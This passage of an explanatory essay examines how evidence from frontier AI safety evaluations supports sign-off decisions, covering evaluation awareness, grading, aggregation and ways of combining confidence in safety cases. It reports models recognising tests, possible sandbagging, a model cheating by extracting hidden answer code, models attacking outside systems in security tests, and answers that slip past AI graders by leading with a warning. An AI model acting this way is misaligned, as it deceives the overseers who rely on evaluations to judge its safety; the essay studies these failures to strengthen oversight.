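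The paper also objects to refusal rates as a measure of safety. M could get a perfect score by refusing every question about biology, but that would make it useless to honest biologists and shrink the benefit B in the signer's formula. Anthropic wants developers to report both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

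A model's behaviour under test is good evidence only if the model behaves similarly in use. It may not if it can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Researchers can sometimes detect this awareness in what the model writes, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for translating a model's internal activity into words. Live in the Future reports that the method detected unspoken signs that Claude recognised a test in 26% of coding problems and 16% of safety tests involving destructive code, but in under 1% of real conversations. These percentages depend on how well the translation works, and Claude may recognise a test without acting differently in it. But the large gap between tests and real use makes it unlikely that the method was only picking up noise.

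A model might deliberately perform below its best on an ability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Successful sandbagging on a test of dangerous abilities would produce a false pass. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that people could instruct a model to sandbag, or that it could do so by itself, for example to improve its chances of release. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

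More realistic tests help to some extent. UK AISI built testing software that imitates real use inside an AI company. When it ran real work through the software, models couldn't reliably tell the results from records of actual use. But its safety scenarios, where a change in behaviour would matter most, remained somewhat recognisable as tests.

After some of its models attacked outside systems during security tests, Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation and ran two newer models through it. Both took harmful actions less often than the earlier model had, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world. The models might have held back in a real system, or their statement might have had little to do with their actions.

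Outside reviewers face the same uncertainty. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It broadly agreed with the company but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests of the model's behaviour. Those tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected other misbehaviour had gone undetected.

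### Deciding what counts as success

Once the transcripts exist, someone has to decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test set has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

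In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
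| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The estimate varied more than twentyfold across the three rows, even though the model and its attempts were the same.

Evaluators usually mark an attempt as a failure if the model found the answer by getting at hidden files. This rule makes sense for testing whether the model can do a programmer's job, but it is less suitable for judging danger. The model has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which an attacker might find very useful, and marking the attempt as a failure hides that skill from whoever signs off on the model.

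### Human and model graders

Most marks depend on someone's judgement of a written answer, and with 30,000 answers the grader is usually another AI model. The simplest check is to compare its marks with people's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) did this for 300 responses to harmful prompts, using GPT-4o as the grader. GPT-4o matched the majority of human raters 99.0% of the time on whether the response was a refusal, and 91.3% of the time on whether it offered a constructive alternative. Model graders seem to do worse on harder judgements. Kumari reports that on Anthropic's benchmark for judging AI safety research proposals, the model tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases.

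A high rate of agreement can be nearly useless if dangerous answers are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers from M are dangerous. A grader that calls every answer safe is right 99% of the time and misses all 10. The signer needs to know what share of the dangerous answers the grader catches. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tests graders on 8,877 questions that use 21 methods of attack, and counts missed dangers and false alarms separately.

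Random misses by the grader do limited damage. If it catches 90% of dangerous answers at random, the upper limit on M's failure rate after a clean run rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000. Consistently missing one kind of dangerous answer is much worse. Anthropic warns that an AI grader may call an answer safe because it includes a warning, even though harmful information follows. If M always puts a warning first, such a grader could miss every dangerous answer, and sending more requests would not reveal the problem.

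Reviewers also disagree about whether a task is broken. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, experienced engineers judged 249 of 286 suspicious tasks broken, while a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken. They differed most over tests that are too lenient and let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, and the researcher and agents in 4.1%. This disagreement is worrying for safeguard tests, where excessive leniency is the fault that produces false passes.

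### From marks to a verdict

The way the developer combines thousands of marks into one verdict can hide a danger. Suppose each of M's replies has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, and each conversation has 20 replies. The failure rate is 1% if the developer counts replies, but 18% if it counts conversations with at least one inappropriate reply. Anthropic recommends failing the whole conversation for one inappropriate reply, which seems right for M, since an attacker may need only one useful answer.

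The results may also be too uninformative to support any verdict. When models get nearly everything right, a test no longer shows how much more they could do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that this happened with most of Anthropic's tests of how well Claude Opus 4.6 works by itself. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that ability. They presumably knew the model well, but a verdict based on their answers is subject to the weaknesses of human judgement that testing was supposed to remedy.

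METR had to do something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no reliable time horizon, so it relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI's abilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. This may well be correct, but a signer who read only the conclusion could easily think that METR's own tests had established it.

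### What reaches the signer

A report can mislead even if every number in it is accurate. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on LessWrong, argues that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a similar post about a more recent model, accepts that the model may be safe but argues that the system card is in places more reassuring than its evidence allows, partly because the AI models that judged the behaviour tests were very similar to the one being tested.

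Simple mistakes also happen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the day after publishing its report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company removed a quotation that had come from a different model. A similar mix-up over a test score could matter a great deal to the person signing off on a model.

She should also find out who could change the text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the understanding was that they would check for confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

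### What good records can secure

Many of these problems are easier to find if the developer keeps a record of where each result came from, known as its provenance. The record should identify the exact version of the model, so the signer knows the tests were run on the model she is approving. It should also include the settings, since the reasoning mode alone halved the success of attacks on Grok.

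Stored transcripts let another grader mark the same answers or let reviewers try a different marking rule. METR, for example, could produce its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol only because it knew which attempts involved cheating. Plans written in advance also help. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, which prevented them from picking whichever measure looked best afterwards. They lowered the threshold for success on one task after the study, but before they knew which participants had used AI, and they reported the change.

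Independent reruns can catch software errors and invented results, but they can't show that a test measures the right thing. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 on that benchmark. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the score honestly. But OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and they affect every rerun in the same way. Similarly, if M's developer left a threat off the list, every rerun will omit it too.

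### M's false passes

If M's safety claim is false, the pipeline could still pass M because of an error at any of three stages. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that the threat description missed the relevant threat, a 2% chance that weak elicitation hid the danger, and a 1% chance that the graders missed it. Of 1,000 unsafe models like M, 20 would pass because of a missed threat. Of the other 980, about 20 would pass because of weak elicitation, and of the remaining 960, about 10 would pass because of grading errors. In total, the pipeline would pass roughly 5% of the unsafe models.

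The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If they tend to affect the same models, the total rate of false passes is lower, possibly as low as 2%. The total can't exceed 5% as long as the three figures are right and nothing else can cause a false pass.

An unsafe model could also pass because of faulty tasks, sandbagging, bad aggregation or misleading reports, which the calculation leaves out. Adding a 1% chance for each would raise the total to nearly 9%. None of the measured error rates can simply replace the assumed ones. For instance, the 99.0% agreement on refusals applies to single answers, but grading errors let an unsafe model pass only if the graders miss all of its dangerous answers.

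The 5% is also optimistic given that the red team's two weeks of attacks had a 32% chance of missing a real gap. To get from 32% to 5%, the rest of the pipeline has to catch more than four fifths of the gaps the team misses. The other tests could catch that many if they are very different from the team's attacks, but the developer would have to show that they do.

Perfect grading would lower M's false-pass rate only to about 4%. Better elicitation could remove up to another two percentage points, but would require more skilled testers and more time. The last 2% comes from threats that nobody listed, so more testing against the same list won't reduce it. The developer needs people who know about attackers and had no part in writing the first list to look for those threats.

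## How confidence combines across a chain of evidence

Suppose M passes its whole evaluation pipeline, which would also pass 5% of unsafe models. Before she saw any of the results, the signer was 90% confident in M's safety claim, so her odds were 9 to 1. How far the pass should move her depends on its likelihood ratio. If safe models always pass, the ratio is

1 / f

where f is the false-pass rate. For M this is 1 / 0.05, or 20. Her odds rise to 180 to 1, which is 99.4% confidence.

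If a pipeline passes 5% of unsafe models, a pass can multiply the odds that a model is safe by at most 1 / 0.05, or 20. If the pipeline also flags 10% of safe models by mistake, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.9 / 0.05, or 18.

If a false claim is certain to cause harm, the signer needs a ratio of 1,111. The pipeline could supply that only with a false-pass rate below about 1 in 1,100, more than fifty times lower than 5%. If only 1 false claim in 50 leads to an attack, she needs 99.5% confidence, or odds of 199 to 1, and a single pass still leaves her slightly below that.

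The developer could try to measure the false-pass rate by sending models with deliberately broken safeguards through the pipeline. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, the pipeline would have to catch all 59 of 59 such models to show with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than 5% of them. To show a rate below 1 in 1,100, it would have to catch all of about 3,300. Even then, the test would cover only gaps that the developer had thought of, and the pipeline may be worse at finding others.

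The signer's 90% confidence already includes the red team's two clean weeks, which raised it from 75%. If that exercise is also one of the pipeline's tests, she should start from 75% so that she doesn't count it twice. The model's passing the pipeline then raises her odds to only 60 to 1, or 98.4%.

### When the evidence is itself a report

The signer knows M's test results only from a report, which may be wrong. Juries have the same problem with witnesses. If a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene of the crime, the jury has to judge whether the defendant was there before it can consider what his presence implies. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982) calls reasoning with such intermediate stages cascaded inference. It credits the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore with first pointing out that most reasoning from evidence has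 these stages.

Schum (2013) describes using likelihood ratios to study how the force of evidence depends on each of its ingredients. For a report of an event, there are four:

- a is the probability of the event if the claim is true.
- b is the probability of the event if the claim is false.
- r is the probability that the source reports the event if it happened.
- w is the probability that the source reports the event if it didn't happen.

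The likelihood ratio of the report is then

[a × r + (1 − a) × w] / [b × r + (1 − b) × w]

The top line covers the two ways to get the report if the claim is true: the event happened and the source reported it, or it didn't happen and the source was wrong. The bottom line covers the same two ways if the claim is false.

Suppose the defendant was certainly at the scene if he is guilty, and had a 1% chance of being there if he is innocent. If the jury knew he was there, the likelihood ratio for guilt would be 100. But the jury has only the word of a witness, who would place him there 90% of the time if he was and 10% of the time if he wasn't. The likelihood ratio for the testimony is 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 8. However strongly his presence would point to guilt, this ratio can't exceed 9, because the witness is only nine times as likely to place him there if he was as if he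 wasn't.

DNA evidence is an extreme case. A laboratory may report a match between an innocent suspect and a sample from the crime scene either because the two people happen to share a DNA profile or because the laboratory made a mistake. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, applied Schum's method to this problem. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the formula simplifies to

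1 / [m + e × (1 − m)]

where m is the probability of a coincidental match and e is the probability that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ. If one person in a billion has the profile and the laboratory errs once in 1,000, the reported match is worth about 1,000 to 1 instead of a billion to 1.

The table gives the odds that the suspect is the source of the sample after a reported match on a one-in-a-billion profile.

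| Odds before the match | No laboratory errors | 1 error in 10,000 | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 billion to 1 | 20,000 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 100 million to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 to 100 | 10 million to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 million to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

The bottom row might describe someone the police found only by searching a database. If the laboratory errs once in 100 times, he is probably not the source, even though his profile matches and only one person in a billion has it. A rarer profile hardly helps once laboratory errors are much more likely than chance matches. In the top row, where the laboratory errs once in 1,000 times, a profile that one person in a million has would give odds of 1,998 to 1, and a profile a thousand times rarer gives 2,000 to 1.

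Thompson, Taroni and Aitken were struck that many courts refused to admit a DNA match without sound statistics on coincidental matches, but no court had rejected one for lack of data on laboratory mistakes. Commentators put the rate of such mistakes between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Analysts usually knew when they were being tested.

M's developer can fall into the same habit, because prompts are easier to count than pipeline errors. Suppose the tests are so thorough that only one unsafe model in a million would pass if every other step worked perfectly, but there is a 5% chance that some other step fails and lets an unsafe model through. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only about 20, and doubling the number of prompts would barely change that figure.

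### Claims that must all be true

A safety case usually needs several claims to be true at once, for example that M's filters work, that its monitoring works, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without either. There are two simple rules for combining the confidence in each claim. The product rule multiplies the confidences, and is exact if the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts and subtracts the total from 1.

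If two claims each carry 10% doubt, the chance that at least one is false is 20% if they are never false together, 19% if they are independent, and 10% if they are always false together. Adding the doubts gives 20%, so the sum is never too optimistic, however the claims are related. It is exact only when the doubts are mutually exclusive. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it is exact when they are mutually independent, but the limit on total doubt is still valid.

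They tried both rules on a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment's main claim is that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its AI offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within five more, and the developer to switch the AI off within one more. The fragment has seven components: three judgments of how well the evidence supports these steps, three assumptions behind those judgments, and an assumption that there is no delay between steps.

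In a made-up example, the three steps have confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives about 22%. The other rule subtracts the total doubt from 100%. The doubts here are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to 115%, so that rule gives zero. This means that no confidence is guaranteed, not that the claim is certainly false. The true figure could be anything from zero to 48%, depending on how the doubts overlap.

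The two rules nearly agree when doubts are small. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components under either rule. They expect that to be very hard to reach, especially where a component is a forecast, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product. Overall confidence of 99.99% would require about 99.9986% in each component, which leaves a doubt of 1 in 70,000, roughly a hundredth of the rate at which the fingerprint examiners declared false matches.

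A full safety case has many more than seven components, and under both rules each new claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. A careful case with a hundred claims can therefore score worse than a sloppy one with five, because the sloppy case leaves out doubts that apply to it too. Although this seems to penalize thoroughness, writing an assumption down doesn't create the doubt about it. If the author of the careful case has justified each small step better, her doubt about each step should also be smaller.

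The rules come from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Its developers no longer recommend either rule for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that the resulting confidence figures are always very low by the top of an argument and hardly depend on how the argument works. They make an exception for steps that build on each other. In the cyberattack fragment, the company can switch the AI off in time only if it has already detected the attack. If 81% is the confidence in the second step given that the first succeeds, and 56% is the confidence in the third given the first two, multiplying is exactly right and again gives about 22%.

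For an argument that divides into separate cases, such as different hazards, they take a weighted average. If 60% of the concern is about one hazard, 30% about another and 10% about everything else, and the confidences are 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%. This makes sense when exactly one of the cases will arise. It would be a mistake for M, because the safety claim about M has to hold against biological, chemical and cyber misuse at once. If the signer is 95% confident that M is safe against biological misuse and 50% confident that it is safe against cyber misuse, she can't be more than 50% confident that it is safe against both, though the simple average is 72.5%.

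### Asking language models for the numbers

Every rule needs starting numbers, and most of them are judgments. Barrett and colleagues tried to make these judgments reproducible with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Their fifty experts were all copies of one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, told to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped when its estimates were close enough, or after five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed less.

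The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's own forecasters, even though the forecasters had more recent information. Then the panel estimated how likely eight defeaters were to hold. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines a step of the argument. The panel rated seven of the eight between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the doubt that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. When the researchers ran the whole procedure ten times, the answers varied by only about four to seven percentage points.

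That consistency helps two reviewers check each other's working, but it is only weak evidence of accuracy. Fifty copies of a model share its training and therefore its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people with different backgrounds. Giving extra weight to experts who don't change their answers may also reward stubbornness.

A test on 100 questions is also too small to check the levels of confidence that a safety case needs. By the rule of three, the panel would have to answer about 210,000 questions without a mistake to support a doubt of 1 in 70,000. The panel also tended to give less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. That may be why it was better calibrated, but it makes the panel unlikely to produce a justified confidence of 99.9986%. Barrett and colleagues present the method as experimental and suggest combining the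 models with human experts.

### Separate lines of evidence for one claim

A developer can also support a single claim with several lines of evidence. For example, M's developer might add a second evaluation by a different organisation, using different methods. Each evaluation has a 5% false-pass rate. If they are independent, an unsafe model passes both only 0.25% of the time, so two passes have a likelihood ratio of 400. The signer's odds rise from 9:1 to 3,600:1, a probability of 99.97%. A third independent line of evidence would raise them to 72,000:1, well beyond her strictest requirement.

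This calculation is very sensitive to common causes, which are single faults that make several lines of evidence fail together. Suppose each line wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models, and a tenth of those false passes have a cause that affects every line. Then the shared cause lets 0.5% of unsafe models through however many lines there are, while each line's other false passes, 4.5% of unsafe models, occur independently of the other lines.

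| Lines that pass M | Odds if the lines are independent | Odds with a shared 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 to 1 | 180 to 1 |
| 2 | 3,600 to 1 | 1,280 to 1 |
| 3 | 72,000 to 1 | 1,770 to 1 |
| Any number | No limit | Below 1,800 to 1 |

Two passes now give 99.92% confidence, and no number of further passes can raise it above about 99.94%. After the first pass, an unsafe model has a 14% chance of passing the second line instead of 5%, because some of the unsafe models that passed the first did so for the shared reason. The second pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 7, and the third by only about 1.4. To reach odds of 9,999 to 1 with any number of lines, the shared part must be below 1 in 1,100, the same limit as for the false-pass rate of a single pipeline.

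When several claims must all be true, doubts with a common cause overlap, so fewer cases go wrong in total and someone who wrongly assumes independence is too pessimistic. The same assumption makes her too optimistic when she combines separate lines of evidence for one claim. A signer who doesn't know how far the lines overlap can use the confidence that the strongest one gives by itself.

Software engineers have tried writing several versions of the same program in the hope that the versions would not share faults. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions from the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more often than independence would predict.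 The programmers had worked separately, yet some had made equivalent mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem. The experiment shows that using separate teams is not enough to make errors independent, although the rate of shared failures doesn't carry over to AI evaluations because it came from student programs for one task.

Repeating a DNA test has similar limits. If two independent tests each err once in 100 times, both will err together once in 10,000 times. But as Thompson, Taroni and Aitken point out, contamination can affect both tests if it happens before the laboratory divides the sample. An analyst may also misread the result the same way twice. In 1993, an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA completely from the rapist's, and the mixture looked like Durham's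 profile. He was released in 1997 after tests at several other places in the genome excluded him. Repeating the original test could easily have produced the same mixture and the same mistake.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003) considered the same question for safety arguments in *Multi-legged arguments*. A two-legged argument supports its claim in two different ways. How much confidence the second leg adds depends on whether its evidence and assumptions can fail together with those of the first. Littlewood and Wright (2007) later modelled an argument with one leg based on testing and another on mathematical verification. In a plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other examples, evidence that seemed entirely favourable lowered confidence in the claim, because surprisingly good results can also be a sign that the engineers' checks are faulty.

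For M, it may be too optimistic to assume that only a tenth of false passes share a cause. Missed threats accounted for about 2 of the 5 percentage points in the false-pass rate, and an outside organisation that works from the developer's list will miss the same threats. Two passes then give odds of about 430 to 1, or 99.8%, and further lines of evidence based on that list can't raise the odds above 450 to 1. That would be enough if only 1 false claim in 50 leads to an attack, but not if a false claim is certain to cause harm. A second organisation that writes its own list might do better, provided the two lists don't come from experts with the same training and the same published examples.

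Two lines may also disagree. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, worked out likelihood ratios for both confirming and conflicting reports from several unreliable sources. If safe models always pass, a single flag proves that M's claim is false, whatever the other line found. But suppose each line wrongly flags 10% of safe models. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 18, and a flag has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105. If the lines are independent, the two ratios multiply to about 1.9, and the signer ends at about 17 to 1, or 94%. She shouldn't settle for that figure if she can find out why the second line flagged M, because the reason could be a software error or the gap itself.

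### Multiplying doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby combine separate lines of evidence by multiplying the doubts, which resembles the calculation for M. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code (instructions that should never run), and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% and the combined confidence is 99.5%.

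The rule is safe for false-pass rates if the lines of evidence are independent, but it can give badly wrong results for confidences. Suppose M's signer starts at 90% and reads two reports on tests that no model could fail. Each report leaves her at 90%. Multiplying the two doubts of 10% gives 99% confidence, although she has learned nothing, because the rule counts her starting confidence twice. She should instead multiply her starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each line, as in the calculation for M.

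Bloomfield and Rushby also allow for doubt about whether the two lines of evidence are different enough. If they are only 90% confident of that, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. This is very cautious, since it is lower than the 95% they had from testing alone. Even if the two lines overlap completely and the second adds nothing, testing still gives 95%. Averaging a 90% chance of 99.5% with a 10% chance of 95% gives about 99%.

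The choice of rule can matter more than the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several rules to the same three confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the three claims support the main claim | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, connection unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Exactly one of three equally likely cases applies | Average | 85% |
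| Separate lines that may overlap completely | Highest confidence | At least 90% |
| Separate lines with independent doubts | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

A developer who wants a high confidence figure has an incentive to describe claims that must all be true as separate lines of evidence. The signer can check by asking what would happen if one of the claims were false. If M's filters fail, does the monitoring still stop the attack, or does it only cover conversations the filters have flagged?

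When the connections are more complicated, an analyst can draw them as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which facts affect which others, with a probability for each connection. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, programmers write software from a specification, and testers use the same specification to decide which outputs are correct. An error in the specification can mislead both groups, so faulty software may pass. A reviewer who sees this in the diagram might check the specification before paying for more tests. For M, the list of threats is like the specification, because both the safeguards and the tests depend on it.

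### Whether the calculations can be trusted

Critics doubt that anyone should calculate confidence in a safety argument at all. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, examined twelve methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proposers had mostly given an example in which the answer looked reasonable, without testing the methods in controlled experiments or on historical cases.

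Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to many of these examples. In one, a system is safe if its designers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.46% confidence in safety. Raising the 85% to 99.9% gave 89.996%. Lowering it to 0.01%, so that the list was almost certainly incomplete, still gave 86.4%. If such a method were applied to M, the developer could lose nearly all confidence in its threat list and the signer would not notice.

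Other methods, such as averaging, hid a weak claim among strong ones. If nineteen claims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, the average is still high. The average also depends on how the author divides the argument. With one claim at 95% and another at 50%, it is 72.5%. If the author splits the first claim into ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, even though the evidence about the system hasn't changed.

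Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these results. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound, and no reviewer would accept a list that is almost certainly incomplete. They also multiply by the confidence in the list instead of averaging it in, which gives an overall confidence of 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. They call the example of splitting a claim into ten contrived, because smaller pieces of evidence should each earn less confidence than the whole.

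The reply works for the hazard list and for extreme cases, but a moderately weak claim is still a problem. Suppose reviewers accept twenty claims as sound, with 99% confidence in nineteen and 60% in the last. The average is 97%, but if the system is safe only when all twenty are true, confidence that it is safe can't be above 60%. Soundness checks don't help unless the reviewers also notice that averaging was the wrong rule. Avoiding known counterexamples also doesn't show that the new method's answers match how often claims prove true. Showing that would take a record of past safety cases and their outcomes.

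Practitioners seem to share the doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. But verbal estimates also have a problem, because people interpret them differently. Before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, officials understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the decision to go ahead. A signer who reads that M is "very likely safe" could take it to mean anything from 90% to 99.99%, and the two ends of that range lead to different decisions.

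The more modest defence is that the figures are useful for comparison even if nobody believes their absolute values. Barrett and colleagues describe them as a way to compare arguments and decide which doubts to work on first.

M's two lines of evidence, for example, both use the same list of threats, and together they give the signer odds of 430 to 1. The developer can either add a third line based on that list or bring in a new group of experts who would halve the chance of a missed threat, but not both. The third line would raise the odds to about 450 to 1, while the experts would raise them to about 825 to 1. If every error rate is really twice as high as the developer thinks, the odds start at about 206 to 1. The third line would then raise them to about 224 to 1, and the experts to about 380 to 1. The experts are the better choice either way, though the developer can't be sure of any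 of these odds.

Such a comparison depends on the relative sizes of the errors. If the list were nearly complete and most false passes came from weak elicitation, a third line with better testers could help more than another review of the list. The developer can at least find out how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the ranking, and then focus on checking those estimates.

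## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

Any probability of an attack that a safety case gives assumes that the case's reasoning is sound, so whoever signs off on M also has to allow for the chance that it isn't.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to do this. They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. However watertight the report's argument looks, the chance that it contains a hidden flaw may be much larger than that. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

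P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound, and it is the only figure in the report. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total probability, and the case where the argument is sound adds almost one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion.

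Even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the same two figures would still give a chance of one in a million. Authors can allow for the failure of a particular step, for example by adding a backup argument, but no argument can fully allow for its own failure. The correction matters mostly when the estimated chance is tiny and the stakes are very high. If the report had put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, adding one in a million would make no practical difference.

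### The correction for M

Suppose the developer's safety case puts the chance of an attack in M's first year at 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the signer's limit, and the signer thinks there is a 5% chance that the case has a serious flaw. (This 5% is not the pipeline's false-pass rate, which was the share of unsafe models that pass. It covers anything wrong with the argument, including a mistake about the false-pass rate.)

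A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If M's safety claim is false in half the cases where the argument is flawed and, as before, 1 false claim in 50 leads to an attack, then a flaw means a 1% chance of an attack. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00051

or about 5 in 10,000, which is five times the limit. The developer's own estimate accounts for only 2% of this. More tests of the same kind might lower that estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and the total would still be about 5 in 10,000.

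The signer can approve M if either the chance of a flaw falls from 5% to about 0.9% or the chance of an attack given a flaw falls from 1% to about 0.18%.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. ("Model" here means a simplified description of the situation, not an AI model.) For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is a law of gravity. The model lists the bodies that matter, with their positions, speeds and masses, and the calculations turn this into a probability of impact. The theory and the model need only be accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's law of gravity often is. The chance that the argument is sound is then

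P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Each part has failed in serious work. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which adds heat inside the Earth.

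Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so they looked for rough comparisons. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but they are unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more reliable. One mistake per 1,000 simple calculations therefore seems a reasonable estimate. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, largely from rounding and copying.

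Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical analysis estimated that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Even that range is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since a paper can be wrong without anyone noticing.

For M, the theory is an account of what attackers need and how an AI model could supply it. The model is the assumption that the tests resemble real use, and the calculations are the test scores and statistics. Suppose the chance of a serious fault is 3% in the theory, 1.5% in the model and 0.5% in the calculations. The chance that all three are sound is then 0.97 × 0.985 × 0.995, or about 95%. Even with perfect calculations, the chance of a serious fault would be about 4.5%, so the developer can't get it near 0.9% by checking the arithmetic. Most of the work would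 have to go into the account of the attackers, which is also the hardest part to test.

### How flaws stay hidden

A result can look overwhelming and still come from faulty equipment. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) timed neutrinos, which are very light particles, as they travelled 730 kilometres through the Earth's crust from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The combined margin of error was about 10 nanoseconds, so the deviation was about six times the margin, or six sigma. If the margin of error was right, chance alone would produce such a deviation only about once in a billion times.

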